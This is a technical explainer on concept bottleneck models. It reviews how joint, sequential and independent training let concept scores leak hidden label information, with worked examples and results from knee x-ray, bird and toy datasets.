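# Do jointly trained interpretable bottlenecks stay meaningful, or do they leak hidden information?

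## What is a concept bottleneck, and what are the three ways to train one?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates the degree to which each concept on a fixed, human-named list is present in an input, such as a photograph, and then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Each unit in the layer that holds these estimates stands for a named concept, whereas the intermediate layers of an ordinary network have no agreed meaning. This layer is called a bottleneck because all the information used to compute the answer must pass through it.

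The idea predates modern deep learning. Researchers used it in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but networks without a bottleneck soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to apply it to any end-to-end network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty when a unit differs from the human annotation of its concept. Only the training examples need these annotations, because the network predicts the concepts for new inputs.

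The model predicts ŷ = f(g(x)), where the concept predictor g turns the input x into k concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and the label predictor f turns those scores into the final answer. In the medical example of Koh and colleagues, x is a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and y is a grade for the severity of osteoarthritis. A radiologist who doubts a grade of "severe" can look at ĉ and find a high score for a bone spur. If she sees that the apparent spur is an image artifact, she can make an intervention, which means overwriting the score with the true value so that f recomputes the grade.

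The design is therefore meant to give a prediction that a person can both read and correct. An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the knee itself, so correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the grade even if swelling only accompanies arthritis and doesn't cause it. Every path from x to y must go through the concepts, though. If a second path (a side channel) bypassed them, f could still use evidence of a bone spur after the radiologist had set the spur score to zero.

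All this assumes that the unit named "bone spur" carries information about bone spurs and little else. Koh and colleagues estimated how well units match their concepts by concept accuracy, or how often the concept predictions are right on held-out data. Whether the assumption holds depends a good deal on how one trains the two parts.

### Three training objectives

Each training example has an input x, annotated concepts c and a label y. Two losses measure prediction error, L_C for the concepts and L_Y for the label. Training computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each of the network's adjustable weights changed slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The three schemes differ in which losses they use to adjust which weights.

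```
Independent:  g minimises  Σ L_C(g(x), c)
              f minimises  Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Sequential:   g minimises  Σ L_C(g(x), c), and then stays fixed
              f minimises  Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Joint:        g and f together minimise
              Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ]
```

The sums run over the training examples, and L_C adds up the losses of all k concepts.

In independent training, f takes the annotated concepts as its input, so g receives no gradient from the label loss. When the model is used, f has to work with the scores g(x), which contain errors, even though it was trained on error-free annotations. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, call this a train-test mismatch.

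Sequential training removes the mismatch by freezing the trained g and then training f on the concepts it predicts, so the gradient of the label loss stops at the bottleneck. Mechanically, this differs little from joint training. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) approximates the sequential scheme inside a jointly trained network just by cutting the gradient flow between the concept estimator and the output head.

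Without that cut, the chain rule gives the weights θ of the concept predictor two gradients at once:

```
gradient for θ  =  (∂L_Y/∂ĉ)(∂ĉ/∂θ)  +  λ (∂L_C/∂ĉ)(∂ĉ/∂θ)
```

The first term pushes the bone-spur score in whichever direction improves the grade prediction, whether or not the knee has a spur. The second pulls the score towards the radiologist's annotation. The label predictor f receives a gradient only from L_Y, because the concept loss does not depend on f.

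| Scheme | Loss that moves g | Loss that moves f | Input to f in training | Input to f in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C | L_Y | annotated concepts | predicted concepts |
| Sequential | L_C | L_Y | predicted concepts, g fixed | predicted concepts |
| Joint | L_C and L_Y | L_Y | predicted concepts, g still changing | predicted concepts |

The concept weight λ sets the balance between the concept loss and the label loss. At λ = 0 the concept term vanishes, leaving an ordinary end-to-end network with a narrow layer. As λ grows without bound, the label loss has less and less influence on the updates to g, so g settles where the concept loss is lowest, while f keeps learning to predict the label from g's scores. Koh and colleagues therefore treat sequential training as the limit λ → ∞. The match is not exact, because if several settings of g fit the concepts equally well, the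 label loss can still affect which one training reaches.

For their main joint models, they chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. The bird model still gives the concepts and the label similar total weight, because the formula multiplies each concept's loss by λ and adds the results. Its 112 concepts at 0.01 have a combined weight of 1.12, against 1 for the label. If the concept losses were averaged instead of added, the same balance would need a λ 112 times as large, so it is risky to compare values of λ across papers.

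### Soft, logit and hard concepts

A concept score can reach the label predictor in several forms. The network first computes a logit ℓ, an unbounded real number. The sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1, called a soft concept. Rounding that probability to 0 or 1 gives a hard concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) call models with soft concepts "Fuzzy" and models with hard concepts "Boolean" in *Concept Embedding Models*.

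The choice between logits, probabilities and hard concepts determines how much information a score can carry besides its concept. Logits of 2 and 4 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98, and both round to "yes". A label predictor f that receives logits can use the gap of 2 between those inputs, but rounding them to hard concepts removes it. For this reason, *CB-SLICE* (2026), a method that uses concepts to explain a model's failures, trains f on hard concepts with a cut-off at 0.5. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, also uses hard concepts, but averages the output of f over yes/no combinations drawn according to the predicted probabilities.

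Rounding also interferes with joint training. A threshold has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient of the label loss cannot pass back through it without a workaround.

How a person intervenes on a concept depends on the form of its score. For a hard or soft concept, the person sets the value to 0 or 1. For a graded concept, such as the degree of joint-space narrowing, the person enters the true grade. Logits are harder to set, because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. They call this rule ad hoc and suspect that it partly explains why interventions helped their joint and sequential bird models less than the independent one.

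In that bird experiment, the sequential and joint models passed logits to f, while the independent model trained f on annotated zeros and ones. Differences between the independent model's results and those of the other two may therefore reflect the kind of input as well as the training scheme.

### The knee and bird datasets

Much of the evidence on concept bottlenecks comes from a few datasets, and the two that Koh and colleagues used became reference points. The knee x-rays come from a long-running American study of 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 when they joined, according to *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, an overview by the US National Institute of Arthritis and Musculoskeletal and Skin Diseases (NIAMS). The version used for concept bottlenecks, usually called OAI after the study, has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence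 grade, a radiologist's rating of osteoarthritis severity from 0 to 4, with the lowest two grades merged.

Radiologists also graded 18 features of each knee. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, such as cysts, because they were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, bone hardening and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Nobody had graded most of these features for patients who never showed definite arthritis in either knee, so the dataset records them as zero on the assumption that they were absent.

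The bird dataset is CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species and had crowdworkers annotate each one with 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. The annotations are noisy; for example, one worker may call a belly red and another may call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

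Every photograph of a species thus has the same "true" concepts, including features that are not visible in the photograph. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines this flaw. Because the labels are shared, a network that can recognise the species could also fill in all 112 concepts without detecting any of them. This is not true of the knee data, since two knees of the same grade can differ in their features. Many of the bird attributes are alternatives to one another, so interventions on CUB are made on whole groups, and one answer about wing colour resets every wing-colour unit.

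### Mutual information and leakage

We need a measure of information to say that a score carries more than its concept. Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty about a variable Y in bits (natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), measures how much learning another variable C reduces that uncertainty, where H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known.

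Take an invented set of 100 knees, half with severe arthritis and half mild, and a concept predictor that gives the following scores for "bone spur":

| Bone spur in truth | Arthritis | Number of knees | Score for "bone spur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | severe | 40 | 0.95 |
| yes | mild | 10 | 0.85 |
| no | severe | 10 | 0.15 |
| no | mild | 40 | 0.05 |

The label's entropy, H(Y), is 1 bit. Knowing whether there is a spur leaves odds of 80 to 20, which have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the true concept carries 0.28 bits about the label. The score carries the full bit because each of its four values occurs with only one severity. Concept accuracy is still perfect, because every score is on the correct side of 0.5.

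The surplus of 0.72 bits is leakage, information in a concept score beyond what the concept's true value contains. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with two inequalities. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), meaning the score for concept i contains more information about the label than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), meaning the score contains more information about another concept j than the true value of concept i does. Real scores are continuous and often high-dimensional, so researchers can only estimate these quantities.

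The invented knees also show why the joint objective can reward leakage. Compared with a predictor that gives 0.95 to every spur and 0.05 to every other knee, the leaking scores raise the average concept loss by about 0.02 nats (assuming the usual cross-entropy loss). But they reduce the minimum label loss from 0.50 nats to almost nothing, so the joint loss falls for any λ below about 22. Havasi and colleagues describe the same problem with cats and dogs, which the concepts "fur" and "tail" cannot separate. A jointly trained concept predictor can score fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, and the label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

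Such a trade is worthwhile only if the concept set is incomplete, meaning that it omits some of the information the input contains about the label. If it omits none, I(Y;X|C) = 0 and there is no further information about the label to leak. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat CUB's 112 species-level concepts as a complete description of the task, whereas Saralajew and colleagues, who start from what annotators saw in each photograph, call CUB incomplete.

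### Concept embedding models and hybrid models

Incomplete concept sets cost accuracy, and two common variants widen the bottleneck to win it back. A concept embedding model, the design of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, represents each concept by a vector of m numbers instead of a single score. For concept i the network computes two vectors from the input, ĉᵢ⁺ for "present" and ĉᵢ⁻ for "absent", and from the pair it computes a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the blend

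```
ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻
```

for all k concepts, which makes k × m numbers in total. Training is joint. To intervene, a person sets p̂ᵢ to 0 or 1. If the model gave a concept a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows it to be present, the blend of one tenth ĉᵢ⁺ and nine tenths ĉᵢ⁻ gives way to pure ĉᵢ⁺. A training trick called RandInt makes such corrections at random during training, so that f gets used to them. The vectors themselves still come from the image, and they differ between two birds for which p̂ᵢ is the same. Even a corrected concept therefore leaves room for information that its name does not cover.

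A hybrid model keeps one score per named concept and adds unnamed, unannotated units meant to capture whatever the concept list lacks. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, point out that this requires joint training, because the missing concepts have no annotations and only the loss on the final label can train the extra units. These units form a side channel, and nothing in the basic design stops them from duplicating a named concept. If they do, correcting the named concept's score may not correct the prediction. Recent language models with this layout are designed to prevent such duplication. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) computes every output as a linear function of known and unknown concepts, and is trained with an independence loss meant to keep the unknown part from encoding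 what the known concepts already represent.

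## What showed that joint training puts hidden information into concepts?

Two short papers from 2021 gave the first direct evidence, one using the knee x-rays and the other a toy dataset small enough to check by hand. Both tested whether a concept's score contained information about the label beyond what the concept's true value could provide. A single score can easily hide such information, and the model learns to put it there during training.

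### A hidden code in a single score

In the invented knee data above, a bone spur was already a clue to severity. Suppose instead that every knee has a spur and a random half have severe arthritis, so the spur tells us nothing about severity. The x-ray also shows how narrow the joint space is, which reveals the severity, but joint space is not on the concept list.

If the concept predictor scores every spur close to 1, the concept loss is almost zero and the label predictor f receives the same number for every knee. It can do no better than predict 50%, at a label loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Suppose the concept predictor instead gives 0.75 to mild knees and 0.95 to severe ones. Both scores round to "yes", so concept accuracy stays at 100%. The mean concept loss rises to

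```
½ (−ln 0.75 − ln 0.95)  =  ½ (0.288 + 0.051)  ≈  0.17 nats
```

while f, which can now tell the two kinds of knee apart, saves up to 0.69 nats. The code lowers the joint loss whenever 0.17 λ is less than 0.69, so it pays for any λ below about 4. Moving both scores closer to 1 makes it cheaper:

| Score for mild / severe knees | Mean concept loss (nats) | Label loss saved (nats) | Code pays for λ below |
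|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.17 | up to 0.69 | 4 |
| 0.98 / 0.999 | 0.011 | up to 0.69 | 65 |
| 0.9998 / 0.99999 | 0.0001 | up to 0.69 | 6,600 |

On paper, no finite λ rules the code out, because the two scores can always move closer to 1 without becoming equal.

Gradient descent can find the code without anyone designing it. Let f predict severe arthritis with probability ŷ = σ(wĉ + b), where ĉ is the spur score. The gradient of the label loss with respect to ĉ is (ŷ − y)w. If w starts slightly above zero, the label loss pushes the spur score up for severe knees and down for mild ones. As the scores separate, training f increases w, which strengthens the push. If w starts slightly below zero, severe knees get the lower scores instead, so the direction of the code depends on how the weights happen to start.

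A person who reads a score of 0.75 will probably take it as mild doubt about the spur, when it means "spur, mild arthritis". *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does not calibrate the concept probabilities of joint models, on the grounds that they don't correspond to the concept predictor's true confidence. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient for a variable if it keeps all the information about the variable, and minimal if it holds nothing else. The concept loss pushes a score towards sufficiency but barely penalises a score that is not minimal.

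The code works only if the x-ray contains the extra information and f can resolve the gap between the scores. To be about 95% confident either way, f needs a weight of about 30 when the scores are 0.75 and 0.95, and about 316 when they are 0.98 and 0.999. Gradient descent builds up such weights slowly, and any penalty on large weights holds them down. Early in training, while f is still guessing 50% and the scores are near 1, the label loss can lower a mild knee's score against the pull of the concept loss only if w is larger than about 2λ. So training may settle without a code even where a code would give a lower loss.

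These obstacles are smaller when f receives logits. Scores of 0.98 and 0.999 correspond to logits of 3.9 and 6.9, which a weight of 2 is enough to separate.

The code also adds less concept loss when the image leaves the concept uncertain. Suppose only 85% of the knees have a spur and the images don't show which ones, so a well-calibrated predictor scores them all at 0.85. Splitting that score into 0.75 and 0.95 adds only 0.05 nats of concept loss, because the loss is almost flat near a well-calibrated score. The split therefore lowers the total loss for λ up to about 14.

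### One concept instead of ten

Koh and colleagues saw a symptom of the problem in 2020, when they replaced all the predicted concepts in a joint knee model trained with λ = 0.01 with the true ones and the error on the grade rose slightly. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) designed a test for the cause in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, credit that paper with showing leakage under joint training.

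The test narrows the bottleneck to a single concept. One feature of a knee usually predicts the grade poorly, so a model that passes on only that feature should also predict it poorly. Margeloiu and colleagues trained such models for each of the ten knee concepts, with λ = 1 as in Koh and colleagues' main knee model. They compared each with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the radiologist's value for the concept. The table gives the root mean square error on a grade that runs from 0 to 3, averaged over five random starts.

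| Concept used | Joint | Sequential | Independent | Concept oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
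| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

Joint models reach errors of 0.44 to 0.50 where the oracle gets 0.59 to 0.80. In the starkest case, concept 10, the true value is among the least informative of the ten, yet a joint model using only that concept does almost as well as one using all ten. Its error also matches the 0.44 that Koh and colleagues measured for an ordinary network with no concept training. A single number named after one knee feature therefore carried about as much information about the grade as that whole network could extract.

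A score with no leaked information can still beat the oracle. Independent models do so on six of the ten concepts, by up to 0.05, although they use the oracle's label predictor and no label gradient reaches their concept scores. A network's graded estimate may sometimes be more informative than a radiologist's whole number. Sequential models match or beat the oracle on all ten concepts, by up to 0.09, which is a first sign that scores can leak hidden information even without training on the label loss. The fairest comparison is between joint and sequential models, because both train f on predicted concepts but only joint training lets the label loss change the scores. Joint models have lower error on every concept, by 0.07 to 0.31.

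A single knee score can carry label information because the radiologists' grades are whole numbers on a short scale, while the score is a real number, and the difference between the two can encode the label. This would barely raise the concept error. In the ten-concept models of Koh and colleagues, the sequential concept scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.527. Shifting them up or down by 0.1 depending on the grade, if the shift were uncorrelated with the existing errors, would raise that only to 0.536, less than 2%. Margeloiu and colleagues give no concept errors for their one-concept models, so readers can't tell from the paper how far those scores had drifted from the radiologists' values.

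With all ten concepts, the test can't reliably detect leakage. The oracle's error falls to 0.16, and no real model comes near that because errors in reading the x-ray outweigh anything gained by leaking. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the same comparison to define leakage as the task accuracy a model achieves beyond that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. By that definition, a model less accurate than this predictor has zero leakage, even if its scores contain hidden information. Exceeding the predictor's accuracy is good evidence of leakage, but failing to exceed it is weak evidence against leakage.

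Margeloiu and colleagues also checked whether f relies on the concepts it should on the bird data. They used integrated gradients, which divides a prediction among its inputs by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Here the inputs are concepts, so the attributions show, for example, how much "black wing" contributed to predicting "crow". They compared these attributions between models using R², which is 1 if one set fully predicts the other and 0 if it predicts nothing.

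| Pair of label predictors compared | R² |
|---|---|
| Concept oracle and sequential | 0.47 ± 0.04 |
| Concept oracle and joint | 0.24 ± 0.07 |
| Sequential and joint | 0.07 ± 0.04 |

The joint model is further from the oracle than the sequential one, as expected if its scores had changed meaning. But I put less weight on this than on the knee test, because even the sequential model's R² is below 0.5. Many of the 112 bird attributes also tend to occur together, so two predictors can weight them differently and still predict the same species. Comparing two oracles trained from different random starts would have shown how much disagreement is normal, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

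### Leaving out one of three concepts

The knee test shows that extra information got through but doesn't identify it. Mahinpei and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew what the information was. They drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, from a bell curve centred on zero and computed seven input features from them, such as x + sin x and the sum of the three squares. The three concepts are whether x, y and z are positive. The label is 1 if at least two of the numbers are positive.

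One of the joint models learned only the concepts for x and y. A model that used only the true values of those two concepts could predict the label with at most 75% accuracy. In a quarter of cases, x and y are both positive and the label is always 1. In another quarter, both are negative and the label is always 0. In the remaining half, their signs differ, so the label depends on z alone and any guess has a 50% chance of being right.

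The paper mostly reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The two concepts leave the ranking to chance only when both cases in a pair have mixed signs, which happens in a quarter of pairs, so the highest possible AUC from the concepts alone is 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. A network trained on the concepts' true values got 0.875, while the joint model got 0.999.

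Its scores must therefore have passed information about z to f. In the mixed half of the data, this is the coin-toss example in a trained network. Mahinpei and colleagues confirmed it by predicting each concept from each unit separately. The table gives AUCs for three joint models with λ = 0.1.

| Bottleneck | Own concept, from the x and y units | Sign of z, from the x and y units | Sign of z, from the third unit |
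|---|---|---|---|
| Three labelled units | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.64 and 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Two labelled units | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.75 and 0.74 | no third unit |
| Two labelled units and one unlabelled | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.68 and 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

The three numbers x, y and z are independent, so the x and y units should be useless for predicting z. When z is missing from the concept list, they predict it with an AUC of about 0.75, and they predict their own concepts slightly less well. They also predict z a little better than chance when no concept is missing. Every model in this experiment was trained jointly, so the table alone can't show that the label loss causes either result. However, accuracy stayed above 90% for every λ up to 0.1 and fell markedly at larger values, as expected if the label loss pushes the missing information into the scores.

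### Why an extra unit and decorrelation did not cure it

Mahinpei and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a third unit without a label, which they hoped would learn the missing information, z, and keep it out of the other two. They report that the third unit did not align consistently with z, with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 over repeated runs.

That figure may be less damning than it looks. The label loss doesn't depend on the sign of an unlabelled unit, and a unit that encodes z perfectly but with the sign reversed has an AUC of 0. If the ± is a standard deviation, a spread of 0.4 means that most runs were far above or below 0.5. The extra unit would then often have held a good deal of information about z, with a sign that varied from run to run.

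The result for the labelled units is harder to dismiss. Their AUC for z fell from about 0.75 to just under 0.7, close to its level when nothing was missing but still above the 0.5 expected by chance. No term in the joint loss steers label information into the free unit or removes it from the labelled ones. The gradient of the label loss reaches all three units, so each can learn some of that information.

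A different loss can give the model the missing incentive to put extra information in unlabelled units rather than in named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a hybrid model on birds with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled units, and added a second label loss computed after replacing the named scores with their true values. This replacement removes anything hidden in the named scores, so only the unlabelled units can supply what the concepts lack. With a strong weight on this term, interventions worked well in a model where they had previously failed. This qualifies the 2021 result by showing that extra units can be useful, though the standard joint loss gives no reason to expect them to be.

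The other remedy was concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020. A whitening layer removes the correlation between a network's internal dimensions, then rotates them so that chosen dimensions line up with chosen concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 is below 4. They aligned two dimensions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left out "is a 3". A small probe network could then predict any of the three concepts from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy.

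Removing correlation does not remove all shared information, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If one score takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. Each dimension of the whitening layer is also a map of numbers, but the usual purity checks reduce that map to one value, so the rest of the map can hold other concepts without affecting the check.

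This is the weakest of the experiments. The result comes from one selected run, because in most runs only one of the two concepts aligned well. Each digit makes up a sixth of the data, so a probe that always predicts "no" is right 83% of the time. The network's final layer received only a pooled average of each map, so the label predictor may have used less information than the probe found in the maps. Mahinpei and colleagues do report that the final layer gave "is a 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" a weight of 0.056. The two concepts matter equally for the task, so reading those weights as an explanation would be misleading.

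### Later tests of the hidden code

By the end of 2021, it was clear that joint training could put a lot of label information into a concept score when the concept list was too short, but much less clear whether this also happened in models with good concept accuracy and a full list.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) answered part of this by repeating the missing-concept experiment on a larger version of the same toy data and on four other datasets, including the birds. They tested a low, a middle and a high λ on each dataset. Leakage was greater with the incomplete concept list in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Raising λ reduced leakage in their models but never eliminated it.

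To show the code, they also plotted the scores for one concept in a toy task with two concepts, where the label is 1 if either is present. At λ = 1, the scores had split into groups according to the label and the other concept. At λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's.

One pair of their models closely resembles the coin-toss example. Both were trained on computer-drawn shapes, with six concepts that fully determine the label, and both had concept and task accuracies of 100% to three decimal places. When Parisini and colleagues replaced every score with the true concept value, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no task accuracy, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33%. Its label predictor had learned to depend on the exact scores, which neither accuracy figure had revealed. Evidently, a model can still learn a code when λ is low, even if its concept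 list is complete and it doesn't need one.

If the direction of a code depends arbitrarily on the starting weights, a label predictor from one training run should fail on concept scores from another. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* by combining the concept predictor from one joint model with the label predictor from another, separately trained one. On drawings of coloured shapes, lowering λ left the original models nearly perfect at the task, but the accuracy of the swapped models fell to chance. Agreement with the true concepts also fell sharply, so an ordinary check of concept accuracy would have detected the problem in this case.

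On the bird dataset with λ = 1, swapping lowered accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points, which is the best evidence against assuming that every joint model has a private code. However, the strictness of λ = 1 depends on whether the 112 concept losses are summed or averaged. The swap test also misses any shortcut that all the models share. For example, networks would pass if they each recognised the species and filled in its standard list of attributes.

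Saralajew and colleagues found signs of such a shared shortcut. When the network saw the whole bird, a probe could name the species from the concept scores alone with 72% accuracy. When they restricted each score to a small patch of the image, the probe's accuracy dropped to 43%, not far from what the human annotations allow. Joint training raised the probe's accuracy again and lowered concept accuracy. On the bird data, most of the species information enters the scores through features elsewhere in the image, and the label loss adds more.

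## Why do concepts leak even when they are trained without the task?

Sequential training fits the concept predictor without the label loss, so no gradient pushes it to encode extra information about the label. Its scores can still carry such information because each is a probability that varies continuously with the whole input, and the concept loss does not require it to depend only on the concept.

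### A score measures distance from a boundary

The simplest concept predictor is one linear layer followed by a sigmoid:

```
ĉ = σ(w·x + b)

w·x + b  =  ‖w‖ × (signed distance from x to the boundary where ĉ = 0.5)
```

A yes/no answer gives only which side of the boundary x is on. The score also gives how far x is from the boundary, and a label predictor can recover that distance exactly because σ is strictly increasing. In a deeper network, the same is true of the features that enter the last layer.

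Lockhart and colleagues describe this as a projection, in which the weights pick out a direction and the score keeps each input's position along it. They built a dataset of four clusters of points, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters. The labels from bottom to top are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the concept is useless for predicting them. If the concept predictor applied σ to the height, the clusters would score about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and the label predictor would only have to learn that 0.27 and 0.88 mean label 1. In their test, the label predictor was 86% accurate with unrounded scores and 50% accurate with rounded ones.

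### Odd or even, without fours or fives

Mahinpei and colleagues tested concepts whose true values could not help with the task, which was to tell odd digits from even ones. They used a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with equal numbers of odd and even digits and no fours or fives in the training or test data. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true answer to both was always no. A label predictor that receives the true concepts can therefore only guess, and is right half the time.

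In one sequential model, each part had two hidden layers of 128 units, and the label predictor received the two concept probabilities. The model predicted parity correctly for 69% of the test images. By Fano's inequality, which links error rates to entropy, the two probabilities must contain at least 0.11 bits of information about parity. All of this information is leakage, because the true concepts contain none.

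The information came from the general layout of the data. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most, and the "is a 5" score had a correlation of −0.67. This component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy, so the two scores in effect gave the label predictor noisy copies of a useful measurement under irrelevant names.

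This set-up favours leakage in two ways. Parity lines up with the main direction of variation in these images, and the concept predictor was never trained on a four or a five, so no positive examples tied its scores to those concepts. The lack of examples seems to matter a good deal. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with 3 and 4 as the concepts, unrounded scores gave 67% accuracy and rounded ones 51%. Putting the threes and fours back narrowed the gap to 64% against 60%. The true concepts allow about 60%, because they determine the parity of a fifth of the images and leave a 50% chance of guessing the rest.

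Leakage can also be large when every concept has plenty of examples. Mahinpei and colleagues made a dataset with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. Label accuracy was 74.5% using the true concepts, 95.9% for a sequential model, and 99.3% for a network with no bottleneck. Since exactly one concept is true of each point, the three predicted scores add up to roughly 1, so only two of them can vary freely, the same number as the input features. The concept predictor had only slightly distorted the two-dimensional input space, so the label predictor could draw almost the same boundary as on the original inputs.

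Task accuracy also depends on choices unrelated to the concepts, so the drop from 99.3% to 95.9% does not show that the three concepts nearly suffice for the task. The model above passed on raw linear outputs, and adding a sigmoid distorted the plane enough to lower task accuracy to 89.5%.

### Concepts with no meaning at all

If a score leaks because it records a position along some direction, scores along almost any direction should leak. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, again with parity as the task. Each "concept" was whether a randomly weighted sum of the 784 pixel values fell below a random threshold. The table gives parity accuracy averaged over ten runs.

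| Number of random concepts | From yes/no values | From sequentially trained scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given the pixels themselves gets 99%, so a hundred random scores keep most of the relevant information. The accuracies in the yes/no column are less surprising given that all the random weights were between 0 and 1. Each sum therefore largely measures how much ink the digit contains, and zeros and sixes usually have more ink than ones and sevens. A hundred thresholds on nearly the same quantity provide little more information than fifty, which would explain why this column levels off near 78%. The gap between the columns, which grows from 3 percentage points to 14, is a better guide to leakage.

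Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version for a common design in which a frozen, pretrained network turns each image into d numbers, z. A linear concept layer computes k scores from z, and a linear label predictor works from those scores. Suppose the concept layer is untrained, with weights drawn at random from a bell curve. The average squared error in reproducing any linear classifier w that works directly on z then satisfies

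```
E(k)  ≤  λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²    for k < d
E(k)  =  0                       for k ≥ d
```

where λ_max is the largest variance of z in any direction. The second line holds because d random directions are almost certainly linearly independent. The label predictor can then solve for z and apply the original classifier, so a layer with as many units as the features beneath it is no bottleneck.

That last step works with any d linearly independent directions, random or not. This matters for models built on vision-language encoders such as CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts to vectors in the same space. These models need no human annotation of concepts, because the score for "curved beak" is the similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector. An unrelated phrase, such as one about pizza, supplies a direction just as well. The label predictor is trained afterwards,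 so Parisini and colleagues expect these models to leak as other sequential models do.

The scores are also poor evidence that a concept is present. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images with and without a given concept and found failure rates of 40–50%, with CLIP often giving the higher score to images without it. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared relevant concepts with random strings in four encoders and found that at least one encoder responded strongly to both.

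Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that a randomly chosen concept set approaches the accuracy of a carefully chosen one as the number of concepts grows. Srivastava and colleagues cite this finding, but their own baseline uses the theorem's untrained random layer instead of concept words. To limit leakage, they allow the label predictor an average of five non-zero weights per class. With this limit and CLIP's image encoder, the random layer reached 25% accuracy on birds, compared with 60% for their model, VLG-CBM.

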